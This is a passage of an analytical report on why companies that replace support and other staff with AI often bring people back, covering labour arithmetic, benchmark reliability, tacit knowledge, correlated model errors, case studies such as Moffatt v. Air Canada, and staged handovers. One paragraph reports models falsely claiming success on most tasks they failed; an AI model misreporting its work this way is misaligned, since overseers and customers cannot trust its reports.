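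This argument depends on where the improvement comes from. If the failure rate falls because the vendor releases better models, every customer benefits. A company could then wait six months, start once the software saves money, and avoid the $300,000 loss. Learning by doing is a reason to start early only if the improvement comes from things a vendor can't supply, such as corrected help pages, better connections to the company's own records and staff who know when to step in.

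Some evidence suggests that redesigning work matters and takes time. Among the 6% of respondents in McKinsey's survey who reported the largest benefits from AI, nearly three-quarters said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. That group had only 92 people, and successful companies may have more money for redesign. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, the productivity gains that executives perceived in 2025 were about three times those implied by changes in revenue and headcount. They expected the implied gains to catch up in 2026, which would mean a delay of about a year between investment and results. One of the researchers, John Graham, told Fortune (2026) that companies were not yet seeing much of the benefit in revenue.

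Such a delay is a reason to adopt AI early, but not to dismiss staff early. The employees whom the software is meant to replace are often the ones who correct its mistakes, and if they leave before it can do their work, the failure rate may stop falling. Keeping them means paying for both the employees and the software during the learning period.

A hiring freeze is a cheaper compromise. If a company expects to need about 20% fewer support staff in two years and 10% leave each year, it can reach that level without dismissing anyone, and it can start hiring again if the software disappoints. Klarna shrank mainly this way, and 29% of the executives in Davenport and Srinivasan's survey reported that their organisations were hiring less but did not report cuts. But the company cannot choose who leaves, and may lose the people it most needs.

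Tara Balakrishnan, who co-wrote the McKinsey survey, argues that companies are increasingly limited by their ability to absorb change rather than by the technology. If she is right, a company that correctly predicts how fast AI models will improve can still cut staff too early because it underestimates how long its own reorganisation will take.

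## Why does AI that handles most cases still fail to replace the staff?

A company that automates 94% of its requests doesn't save 94% of its labour, because some requests take much longer than others. Companies usually publish the share of cases their software handles, but the number of employees they need depends on hours of work. Errors, unwritten know-how and customers who want to deal with a person reduce the savings further. A better AI model would fix some of these problems, but others come from how the company organises its work.

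### A few hard cases take much of the time

Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests a day. An employee needs 4 minutes for each of the 9,400 easy ones and 30 minutes for each of the 600 hard ones. The share of easy requests matches the 94% that IBM advertises for its human resources chatbot, but the times are invented. If each employee spends seven hours a day on requests, the company needs 132 people. If software then handles every easy request, the company still needs 43 people for the hard ones. Automating 94% of the requests therefore removes about 68% of the labour.

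That would be a large saving, but only if the software gets every easy request right. Suppose a tenth of the automated requests come back as 30-minute cases, because an employee has to find out what the software did, undo it and then do what the customer originally wanted. About 83% of the original labour would then remain, and a company that had already cut its team to 43 would have to hire 67 people.

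| Scenario | Hours of work a day | Staff needed | Share of original labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 927 | 132 | 100% |
| Software handles every easy request correctly | 300 | 43 | 32% |
| A tenth of automated requests come back | 770 | 110 | 83% |
| A fiftieth of automated requests come back | 394 | 56 | 43% |
| A tenth come back, but software also takes on a third of the hard requests | 680 | 97 | 73% |

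Each automated request saves employees 4 minutes, but each one that comes back takes them 30, so the saving disappears if about 13% come back. Even then, 94% of first contacts would end without involving an employee.

A better model can make fewer mistakes on easy requests or take on some of the hard ones. In this example, making fewer mistakes helps much more. Cutting the returns from a tenth to a fiftieth reduces the staff needed by another 54 people, while giving the software a third of the hard requests reduces it by only 13.

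Hard requests are also the ones that software handles worst. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) traces much of the difficulty to goals that depend on each other and instructions that apply only under certain conditions. A traveller might want to change a flight if the hotel will move the booking, and otherwise cancel both. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 555 simulated business tasks, and every system scored 5 to 27 percentage points lower on the hard tasks than on the easy ones. Customer support was by far the hardest of the nine kinds of work. The systems completed 56% of support tasks on average, and the best completed 68%.

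### Small errors add up over many steps

If a request takes ten steps and the software gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). To complete the whole request 98% of the time, it would have to get each step right 99.8% of the time.

Real requests can be longer. *𝜏-knowledge*, a test from Sierra, which sells customer service AI, simulates support at a bank. Its tasks need an average of 9.5 tool calls, such as looking something up or changing a record, and some need 33. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, all 33 would succeed only 51% of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, so software that checks its own work can do better.

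A company also needs software that handles the same request correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When success had to be consistent across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. Given several tries, the same five could solve every group of questions, so the drop came from inconsistency rather than inability.

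Models should do better on everyday work than on this test, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had got wrong. Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the result is more relevant to counting stock than to answering emails.

Tests of business tasks show a similar gap. Banerjee and colleagues ran their tasks three times, and Sierra ran each of its tasks four times. *AutomationBench-AA*, Artificial Analysis' independent run of a test created by the software company Zapier, measures how much of an office workflow an AI system completes and whether it breaks any rules.

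| Task and model | Looser measure | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| Customer management, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% of tasks on an average run | 78.2% on all three runs |
| Office workflows, Gemini 4 Neon | 94% of objectives completed | 79.3% when breaking a rule forfeits the whole task |
| Bank customer support, GPT-5.5 | 37.4% of tasks on the first try | 20.6% on all four tries |

Encouragingly, Gemini kept failing many of the same customer management tasks. It passed 85.5% of tasks on an average run and 78.2% on all three runs. If its failures had been random, it would have passed only about 63% on all three. A company could therefore run typical requests several times before launch to learn which kinds to leave with people. A single run would miss some of them, because results vary between runs. Gemini passed 480 tasks in the second run and 480 in the third, but the result changed for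 30 tasks.

A company can also overestimate its software by grading only the replies. In one trial by Banerjee and colleagues, the reply was fine, but the software had placed a $15.50 order twice and doubled the customer's loyalty points. For the four systems they analysed this way, grading only the replies overstated success by about 11 percentage points. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, three older models wrongly reported success on between 72% and 91% of the tasks they failed. Such failures can lead customers to contact the company again days later.

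Models are quickly becoming more reliable. The best score on the office workflows rose from 48.6% in July to 79.3% by late November, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). When *AutomationBench* introduced the test, the best models scored below 10% under Zapier's own scoring, which gives no credit for partly finished work. The best now complete 68% of the marketing and operations workflows, but only 46% in customer support and 43% in human resources, two departments where companies have been keen to automate. The models in this test can't ask anyone a question, so they might do better if they could ask a colleague.

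Results for whole pieces of work are lower but also rising. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges found the best AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of freelance projects, up from 2.5% when the test began. That result predates the strongest models of late 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models, including the two in the title, on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

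### Nobody has written down much of the job

Tacit knowledge is what experienced workers know how to do but nobody has written down. In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", a line quoted in *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on sharing such knowledge at work. *Hivemind* attributes most failures to share knowledge to causes such as people being too busy to explain what they do, or working remotely and having few casual conversations in which it would come up. Some workers also deliberately hide what they know, but the paper considers this a smaller part of the problem.

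Suppose one supplier always bills delivery separately, so its invoices never match the orders. An accounts clerk who knows this approves them anyway, but software that follows the written rule will reject every one. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer et al., 2026) describes this kind of problem in purchasing, where the right decision may depend on how experts have repeatedly settled the same mismatch.

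Missing knowledge is especially risky when nothing reveals that it is missing. *PRAXIS* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, describes an agent that needed to follow a convention that appeared neither in its instructions nor in the code it could search. The agent submitted a tidy program that failed every test. A company can set up its software to send difficult cases to an employee, but the software won't send a case that looks routine.

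Companies also overlook work that was never in the job description. Betsy Summers, an analyst at Forrester, told Bussewitz that this includes sensing people's moods and holding impromptu meetings. Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, argues that companies count what their automation produces but not the problems employees had been handling. When an employee catches a mistake before it causes trouble, a manager deciding whether the company still needs that employee may have no record of it. But Illingworth goes too far in claiming that none of Ford, IBM and Commonwealth Bank found that the technology couldn't do the work. Ford's executives said their AI tools had fallen short.

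Writing everything down would not be enough for AI to replace the staff. Sierra tests AI on a simulated bank with 698 documents covering its products and procedures, and a typical task requires information from about 19 of them. The best model when the test launched in March 2026 completed 25.5% of tasks on the first try. The share rose to only about 40% when Sierra gave the software the right documents, so most of the failures came from applying the documents rather than finding them. For example, the software had to notice that a disputed payment affects a request for a higher credit limit and handle the two in the right order.

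Models have since improved at this too, with the best scoring 51.3% on Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*. But results also depend on how a company builds its system. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026) compares customer service agents built by AI with ones built by human experts. The experts' agents passed 82.2% of the tests overall. Agents built by one of the AIs passed between 48% and 73% in airline, retail and telecoms support, but only 5.9% in banking, where the rules and product details run to 2,969 separate facts, compared with 155 or fewer in each of the others. The experts used open-weight models, which anyone can download, far more often than the AIs did. Since the strongest models are generally not open-weight, the experts' advantage probably came from how they built the agents rather than from access to a better model.

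A better model can't look up a rule that nobody recorded, but it may be able to infer the rule by observing experts. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) cites research in which language models extracted useful tacit knowledge from experts' behaviour. This works only while the company still has those experts, and many of Ford's had already left. A better model also doesn't correct a failure that Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, described to Bussewitz: organisations spend too little time understanding how their work gets done before they automate it.

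### One fault can affect every case at once

Suppose a company has 100 customer service employees, each with a 5% chance of misunderstanding a new refund rule. About five of them will get it wrong, and about 5% of customers will get a wrong answer. If software handles every customer and has the same 5% chance of misapplying the rule, there is a 5% chance that every customer gets a wrong answer. The average error rate is the same, but the company needs a much larger reserve of staff to cope with the bad outcome. Similarly, YouTube's stricter automated removals in 2020 applied across the whole platform, not just to the videos one moderator reviewed.

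In the earlier example, a fault that sends another tenth of the automated requests back to staff creates 470 hours of extra work in a day. That is 67 person-days of work for a team of 43 that is already busy with hard cases. The original team of 132 could have postponed some routine requests for a day, but the smaller team has none.

Running several copies of the same model and taking a vote gives little protection against errors, because the copies tend to make the same ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested copies of a model on 50 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.68 between their errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. With a correlation of *ρ*, *N* copies are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters, so ten copies are equivalent to only about 1.4. In the experiment,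 ten copies trading in a prediction market were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone.

A company could use another developer's model as a check, but that may help less as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make similar mistakes, which also affects setups where one model judges another's work. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that estimates of how much models agree beyond what we should expect depend on how independence is defined and which models and questions are compared. For example, two unrelated models may both get a question wrong simply because it is hard, as two unrelated people might.

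Shared errors are especially harmful to people who could otherwise try again. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that when banks or employers use the same model, a person wrongly rejected by one may be rejected by all of them. A customer who gets a wrong answer and calls back has a similar problem, because the same software may well repeat the mistake, whereas a second call to human staff may reach someone who understands the rule.

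Uniform errors are, however, easier to correct. Once the company finds the fault, it can fix it everywhere with one change, whereas it would have to find and retrain each of the five employees who misunderstood the rule. A better model should have fewer faults, but each one can still affect every case. The damage depends on how soon the company notices and whether it has people who can take over.

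### People lose the practice that hard cases demand

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a paper mainly about industrial plants where operators supervise automatic controls. Designers often automate as much as they can because they see the operator as unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator also has to take over when the system fails. Running a failing plant takes more skill than running a normal one, and skills fade without use, so automation can make the operator's job harder while taking away the practice needed to do it.

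Bainbridge also noted that the operators of the time had learned their skills by running plants manually, and that their successors would not have that experience. A company can therefore automate successfully for years while relying on skills it no longer teaches.

Customer service fits Bainbridge's argument only in part. In the example of 10,000 requests, each employee handled four or five hard cases a day before automation and handles 14 afterwards, so experienced staff get more practice at them. But employees also lose roughly 71 easy requests a day, which is a bigger problem for beginners. Handling thousands of ordinary refunds teaches people to spot an odd one quickly, so a beginner who starts with disputed refunds has nothing to compare them with. If a tenth of the experienced staff leave each year, about half will have gone after seven years, and the company may not notice the loss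 of skill until then.

The argument fits better where people mainly approve the software's decisions, such as when moderators confirm deletions or engineers review AI-written code. Bainbridge pointed out that people can't stay focused for long on a display where little happens. If the software is right 98% of the time, a reviewer sees one mistake in every 50 decisions. If a better model is right 99.8% of the time, the reviewer sees one in 500 and is more likely to approve that mistake out of habit.

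A better model therefore makes fewer mistakes but makes it harder for people to catch those that remain. Only the organisation can keep its staff's skills up, for instance by giving beginners some routine requests that the software could have handled. Doing so gives up part of the saving and looks wasteful in a budget because the benefit comes years later.

### Some customers want a person who can take responsibility

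Customers may ask for a person even when the software could solve their problem. Lucy Beaumont of the testing firm SHL told Bussewitz that angry customers want someone to listen to them and "really want a human on the other end of the line". She offered no figures, and many people don't mind dealing with AI. In Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment, most applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer.

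The two are compatible because an applicant has no grievance with the interviewer. Someone whose bank has wrongly frozen their account may want more than a correct explanation. They may also want a person who can admit the mistake, make an exception and be accountable if the account is still frozen tomorrow. Holtom told Bussewitz that customer service takes creativity within limits, a combination that is hard for a machine. An employee might waive a fee for a recently bereaved customer even though the policy doesn't mention bereavement, but know that the company wouldn't accept waiving the whole debt.

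Letting customers choose a person requires fewer extra employees than companies may fear. Suppose 5% of the customers with easy requests in the example insist on an employee. At 4 minutes each, their 470 requests take about 31 hours a day, the work of four or five people. The company needs 67 extra people if a tenth of automated requests come back as hard cases. Customers' preference for people therefore explains only a small part of why companies still need staff, unless far more than 5% insist or the company makes them so angry that their easy requests become hard ones.

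A better model can recognise sooner that a customer needs a person. Sierra found that when customers grew frustrated, GPT-5.5 looked up the bank's procedure for transferring them, while weaker models continued with their original plan. A company can also let its software waive small fees. But software can't be held accountable for a bad decision, so the company still has to name a person who can be. Transferring a customer to an employee who can only repeat the software's decision doesn't help the customer.

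## What do the post-mortems say about how AI should be deployed?

Few companies publish a formal post-mortem of what went wrong and why after handing work back from AI to people. Commonwealth Bank conceded that it "should have been more thorough" in assessing which roles it needed, according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. Most companies have said less, so the lessons have to come from executives' remarks, letters to investors, labour disputes, legal rulings and leaked documents.

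All of these accounts are biased in some way. Executives tend to speak when they have a success to explain, as Ford's did just before a quality award. Letters to investors make a retreat sound prudent. A union has reason to emphasize both the employer's mistake and its own part in correcting it, and employees who leak documents are often unhappy. Tribunals test claims more carefully, but they see only the evidence the two sides bring.

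### The main cases compared

Six cases are documented well enough to compare. Zillow closed a business instead of returning work to people, but it explained the decision in unusual detail in its letters to investors.

| Case | What the company measured beforehand | Who could object | What triggered the change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Chats handled, speed, satisfaction, repeat issues | Customers, through ratings | Chief executive's view that cost had counted for too much | Small pilot with freelance agents; promise of access to a person |
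| Commonwealth Bank | Calls saved by the voice bot | A union, at a tribunal | Union dispute over rising calls | 45 jobs kept; apology; review of processes |
| Zillow | Profit or loss on resold homes | Investors, after quarterly results | Losses on homes it had bought or agreed to buy | Business closed; about a quarter of staff cut |
| YouTube | Unclear; lockdowns forced the change | Video owners, through appeals | Reviewers became available again | Reviewers again decided on flagged videos |
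| Ford | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; many veterans had left | Disappointing quality | About 350 veterans hired; weekly design reviews |
| Meta's Project OT | Code changes, shipped features, incidents | Staff, in internal posts | Unknown; weak results and staff anger came first | November layoffs dropped; some engineers returned to old teams |

Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Meta all measured how much their software did, which is easier than measuring how well customers or colleagues fared. None of the six companies is known to have decided in advance what result would make it bring people back. But six cases are few, and they are known because something went wrong in public. Companies that took the same risks without such problems would not appear in the table.

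### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers's decision on a small claim at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is the most detailed public account of an AI system's mistake. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family.

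The chatbot wrongly replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the discount by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on bereavement travel, which said the airline did not accept claims after the journey.

Moffatt bought tickets there and back for C$1,640.36 and applied for the discount within a week. After months of emails, Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer in February 2023. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. But Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund.

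At the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

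Air Canada also said that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another, and should not have to check one against the other. Finally, the airline relied on the terms of its contract with passengers, but it did not give the tribunal a copy.

To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it was careless in making the statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that Moffatt lost money as a result. Rivers found all five. He awarded C$650.88 for the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the discounted tickets would have cost, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02. The award seems to be C$10 too low, because Rivers gave the total for the original tickets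 as C$1,630.36, while the two prices he lists add up to C$1,640.36.

The ruling is often cited but carries little legal weight. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and an employee rather than a lawyer appears to have argued the airline's case. Barry Sookman (2024), in a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental development of earlier law on automated tools. The ruling is also weak evidence about today's chatbots. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it almost three weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may have been giving a scripted answer that someone had written incorrectly.

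For deployment, the source of the mistake matters less than its consequences. A company that hands customer conversations from employees to a chatbot is still responsible for what the chatbot tells them, and a wrong rule can mislead every customer who asks until somebody corrects it.

### Measure solved problems

The best-supported lesson is to count problems solved rather than contacts closed. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI assistant at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in early 2024. The assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat, and the human agent could send, edit or ignore them. The researchers randomly gave it to 2,895 of 5,940 agents, all with less than a year's experience, who together handled about 2.56 million chats in four weeks.

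Agents with the assistant identified the customer's problem 8.2% faster and finished chats 1.1% faster. The share of dissatisfied ratings fell by 1.2 percentage points from 35%. But customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. A manager who looked only at speed and ratings would have concluded that the assistant helped agents solve more problems.

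The average also hid a decline among the fifth of agents with the best ratings before the experiment. When they used the assistant, their ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. Ni and colleagues found that these agents spent more time attending to other chats and replied more slowly, so the assistant may have disrupted a routine that already worked. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the day after the experiment ended, before the three-day window for the last chats had closed.

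Klarna doesn't fit this lesson neatly, because it reported fewer repeat issues but its chief executive still spoke of lower quality. Separate figures for simple and hard problems might have explained the difference. Such figures would not be enough at Ford, because design faults can take years to appear.

### Let front-line staff challenge the figures

Commonwealth Bank's staff knew that managers were offering overtime while the bank cited fewer calls as a reason to cut jobs. They could challenge the cuts because they had a union and access to a tribunal. The bank dropped the cuts four days before the next hearing, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The timing doesn't prove that the hearing forced the decision, but the staff's account was clearly harder to ignore once a tribunal could ask about it.

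Meta's infrastructure staff also warned early about reliability. Their first posts appeared in March 2026, and by June at least 11 units were working in the small AI-based teams that Project OT called for, Stan reports. The warnings were visible within the company, but no one outside management could make it respond to them.

Staff are not always right, however. Most recruiters in the Philippine hiring experiment wrongly expected AI-led interviews to be worse. At IBM, satisfaction with human resources fell after the company forced managers to use its chatbot, but later recovered. Staff with a veto could have stopped both projects.

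Giving staff access to the evidence would be more useful than giving them a veto. Commonwealth Bank could have shown its call-centre teams the weekly call numbers, overtime hours and queue lengths, and asked them to explain any mismatch with the bot's results. If there had really been 2,000 fewer calls a week, these figures would have supported the bank's case.

### Keep staff until results hold through a peak

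Commonwealth Bank had at most two months of results from its voice bot when it told the union about the redundancies. A test in a quiet period can't show how a smaller team will cope in a busy one.

Zillow made a similar mistake with home prices. It sped up its buying after one good quarter, before its models had been tested in a slowdown.

Waiting for a peak works best in businesses with predictable peaks, such as shops before Christmas or tax advisers before a filing deadline. It would not have helped Zillow much, because housing booms and slowdowns don't come at regular times. It also doesn't suit work like Ford's, where the delay before faults appear matters more than the season.

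Many companies could not say how many staff they need when demand peaks. In July 2026 Gartner surveyed 297 heads of human resources and found that 19% of organisations had workforce planning that effectively showed leaders how work was changing and what difference AI made. Those organisations were 1.4 times as likely to exceed their revenue goals, but this may be because well-run companies are better at both planning and meeting revenue goals. Gartner also sells advice on planning, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

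### Choose the trigger for reversal in advance

A company that has announced an AI project, spent money on it and promised savings will find reasons to continue. Those reasons are easier to resist if the company has agreed beforehand on what result would stop the project.

Zillow came closest, with its target of staying within two percentage points of breaking even. Its return in the second quarter of 2021 was far above that range, which meant its forecast had been much too low, even though the high return looked like good news. If Zillow had agreed to slow its purchases whenever results left the range in either direction, it would have had a reason to do so before its buying peaked in the third quarter. Its executives might not have kept to such a rule in a boom.

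Triggers can also be too sensitive. At YouTube in 2020, a rule that switched off the software as soon as errors rose would have left more harmful videos online. A sensible trigger has to be based on how the AI system compares with what the company would do without it.

Air Canada needed a procedure that a single chatbot error would trigger. By February 2023, an employee had seen proof that the chatbot was giving customers the wrong rule. A company can decide in advance that, once it confirms such an error, it will stop the chatbot from answering questions on that topic the same day and have staff contact the customers who received the wrong answer.

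### Keep enough people for escalations

YouTube could restore human review within months because it still employed its reviewers. Meta may find this harder to do after the cuts its moderation staff describe. A promise that customers can always reach a person does little to help them if they have to wait several hours.

The staff a company keeps in reserve for a bad failure look idle most of the time, so cutting them is an obvious way for a new manager to save money.

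### Assisting staff before replacing them

Companies can also start by giving AI to their employees instead of putting it in front of customers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support agents, mostly in the Philippines, at a large American software company. The agents answered technical questions from small businesses, spending about 40 minutes on each. An assistant built on GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, suggested replies and linked to relevant documents. It made no suggestion when it had too few past examples of a topic, and the agent always decided what to send.

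The company introduced the tool gradually, starting in August 2020 with a pilot of about 50 agents, around half of whom were randomly chosen to get it. In October, 5% of the agents in an average team had it, and by January 2021, 70% did. The researchers compared each agent's results before and after getting access with those of agents who did not yet have it.

| Measure | Before | Change with the assistant |
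|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Average length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points, not statistically significant |
| Customer satisfaction (net promoter score) | 80 | Almost none |

Less skilled agents gained most, solving about 30% more problems per hour. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The developers had trained the assistant to give extra weight to chats by top performers, so it probably passed on some of the tacit knowledge that companies lose when they dismiss experienced staff. Agents kept some of the improvement when the assistant went down, which suggests they had learned from it.

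The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Alibaba's best agents fared worse too, so the pattern doesn't seem limited to one company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that the best agents increasingly followed the tool's suggestions, which would leave later versions of the tool with fewer original answers to train on.

A 15% rise in output per hour means the same work takes about 13% fewer hours. Industry estimates cited in the study put annual turnover in contact centres at 60%, or about 5% a month. A company with that turnover could make the whole saving in under three months by not replacing people who leave. The study found that newer agents were less likely to leave once they had the assistant, so the saving would take slightly longer.

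Having AI assist staff is a good first step, but the study doesn't show that this works better than replacing them, because no group of customers dealt with the AI alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. Once software answers a type of question better than the staff do, an employee who edits every reply may make the service worse as well as slower. A company will find out when that happens only if it compares the software's answers with the staff's.

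### How a staged handover works

A staged handover moves work to AI in reversible steps, each of which depends on measured results. For example, a company might have 100 support employees who each work 35 hours a week and together answer 21,000 contacts a week, at 10 minutes each. Before changing anything, the company records how many customers come back about the same problem within seven days. It finds that 12% do, and counts the other 88% of customers' problems as solved.

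The software then drafts replies for employees. Next, it answers 5% of contacts by itself, chosen at random so that it gets the same mix of questions as the staff. The table is based on the assumption that a tenth of the contacts the software answers come back to an employee, who needs 30 minutes to fix each one.

| Step | Contacts the software answers each week | Minimum length | Staff needed in a normal week | Staff kept |
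|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | 0 | 4 weeks | 100 or slightly fewer | 100 |
| 5% | 1,050 | 4 weeks | 97 | 100 |
| 25% | 5,250 | 8 weeks | 83 | 100, falling to 90 |
| 50% | 10,500 | Until a peak has passed | 65 | 90, falling to 80 |

The company moves to the next step only if the software's share of solved problems is within two percentage points of the employees' share. It goes back a step if the gap exceeds five points in any week, or if customers wait twice as long as usual for a person.

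The minimum lengths are based on the margin of error in the software's results, which is about two points either way after one week at the 5% step and about one point after four weeks. After one week, a gap of two points could easily be chance, but a gap of five points is large enough to act on.

Rare but serious errors take longer to find. If the software makes a dangerous mistake in one contact in 1,000, such as giving a stranger access to an account, there is a 35% chance that no such mistake will occur in the first week. The company should therefore keep contacts that could cause such harm out of the trial until it has tested the software on them separately.

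The company reduces staff only by not replacing people who leave, about five a month. At the 50% step it has 80 people and needs 65 in a normal week. But it would need 78 if contacts rose by 20% in a busy season, and 80 if a fault doubled the share of automated contacts that come back. If both happened at once, it would need 96 and would have to use overtime or accept long queues.

The spare staff also let the company partly reverse the handover. With 80 people, it could return to the 25% step with a little overtime. A company that had cut its team to 65 would be 18 people short for that step. Neither could quickly go back to answering everything by hand, so even a careful handover becomes harder to undo as it goes on.

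### What the rules require

Most rules on automated decisions protect the people those decisions affect, not the employees whose work the company automates. These rules can still limit how much a company can automate without human review.

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone if these have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. Companies can still make such decisions when a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. In cases of contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A decision may therefore still fall under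 Article 22 if an employee approves whatever the software recommends.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers complaints about content moderation. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024, with exemptions for small companies. Users have at least six months to complain about a removal or suspension. Platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff, and not by automated means alone. If software alone rejected Camille Hanson's appeal against the loss of her accounts in Portugal, it is hard to see how Meta complied. But "supervision" may not require a person to read every complaint.

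Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, watch for their own tendency to overtrust them, override their output and stop them. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, deciding whom to promote or dismiss, and assessing people's creditworthiness. An ordinary customer service chatbot or stock-counting app would usually not count as high-risk.

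These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed above. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly intended to let technical standards be ready first.

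Stan reports on a lawsuit over dismissal software, in which 26 employees accuse Meta of using AI systems that targeted workers on medical leave for the May layoffs. Meta says that people, not AI, decide performance ratings and promotions.

Australia's rules protect employees more directly. Industry awards and workplace agreements must require employers to consult staff about major changes, including new technology. An employer that ignores this duty can't defend a dismissal as a genuine redundancy. Information Age's *Worker on $155k wins unfair dismissal over AI* (2026) describes a case in which the company had already decided to end the worker's employment. But the standard consultation clause applies only once the employer has made a definite decision to change, and it lets employers withhold confidential information, so it might not have given Commonwealth Bank's staff the call figures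 they wanted. The prime minister has since announced legislation with mandatory AI protections and a regulator to enforce them, according to *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, a statement by the ACTU, Australia's trade union federation.

The closest thing to a rule on reversal is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the American standards agency NIST published in January 2023. It recommends that organisations assign responsibility for overriding or deactivating AI systems that don't perform as intended, have a way to do so, and plan how to retire systems safely. It sets no threshold for switching a system off and does not require organisations to keep the staff who would take over the work.

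### Do these safeguards cost more than a reversal?

A company could reasonably reply that all this costs more than correcting an occasional mistake. In the staged handover, keeping 80 people instead of 65 for three months costs $180,000 at $4,000 a month each. Industry estimates cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the cost of replacing an American support agent at $10,000 to $20,000, so replacing 15 would cost about $225,000. If that were the whole cost of cutting staff too early, waiting would save money only if the chance of a reversal was above 80%.

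Rehiring replaced workers may cost a company more than filling an ordinary vacancy, but it can hire other people instead. *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) reports that, besides higher pay, 42% of the replaced workers in the SHL survey would want job security guarantees before returning.

The harm done before the reversal usually matters more. If cutting jobs too early also costs the company $500,000 in refunds, repeat calls and lost customers, waiting is cheaper once the chance of a reversal is above about 25%. In Robert Half's survey, roughly 30% of the organisations that had cut jobs after introducing AI later restored some of them, though not always because the AI had failed. That rate is near the 25% threshold, so the decision is close on these invented costs, and a company whose mistakes cost little may be right to move fast. Starbucks lost little by trying its counting app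 because its baristas were still there. Zillow wrote off $304 million, which would have covered the cost of a much more cautious approach.

Keeping spare staff is the expensive safeguard. Tracking repeat contacts, showing staff the call figures and writing down a trigger all cost very little.

The calculation leaves out other people's losses. A business owner who is locked out of a Facebook account may lose their livelihood, while Meta has billions of other users. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02 for its wrong advice only because one customer kept a screenshot and pursued the claim for more than a year. When most customers give up, a company can save money by checking too little, even if its customers lose more than it gains.

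## What happens after a reversal?

After a reversal, people do the work again, but they may be different people, have a new job title, or work in another country. Companies often keep using AI too. Klarna, Commonwealth Bank, Ford and Meta all did, while Starbucks and McDonald's withdrew the systems that had been doing the work.

### New job titles

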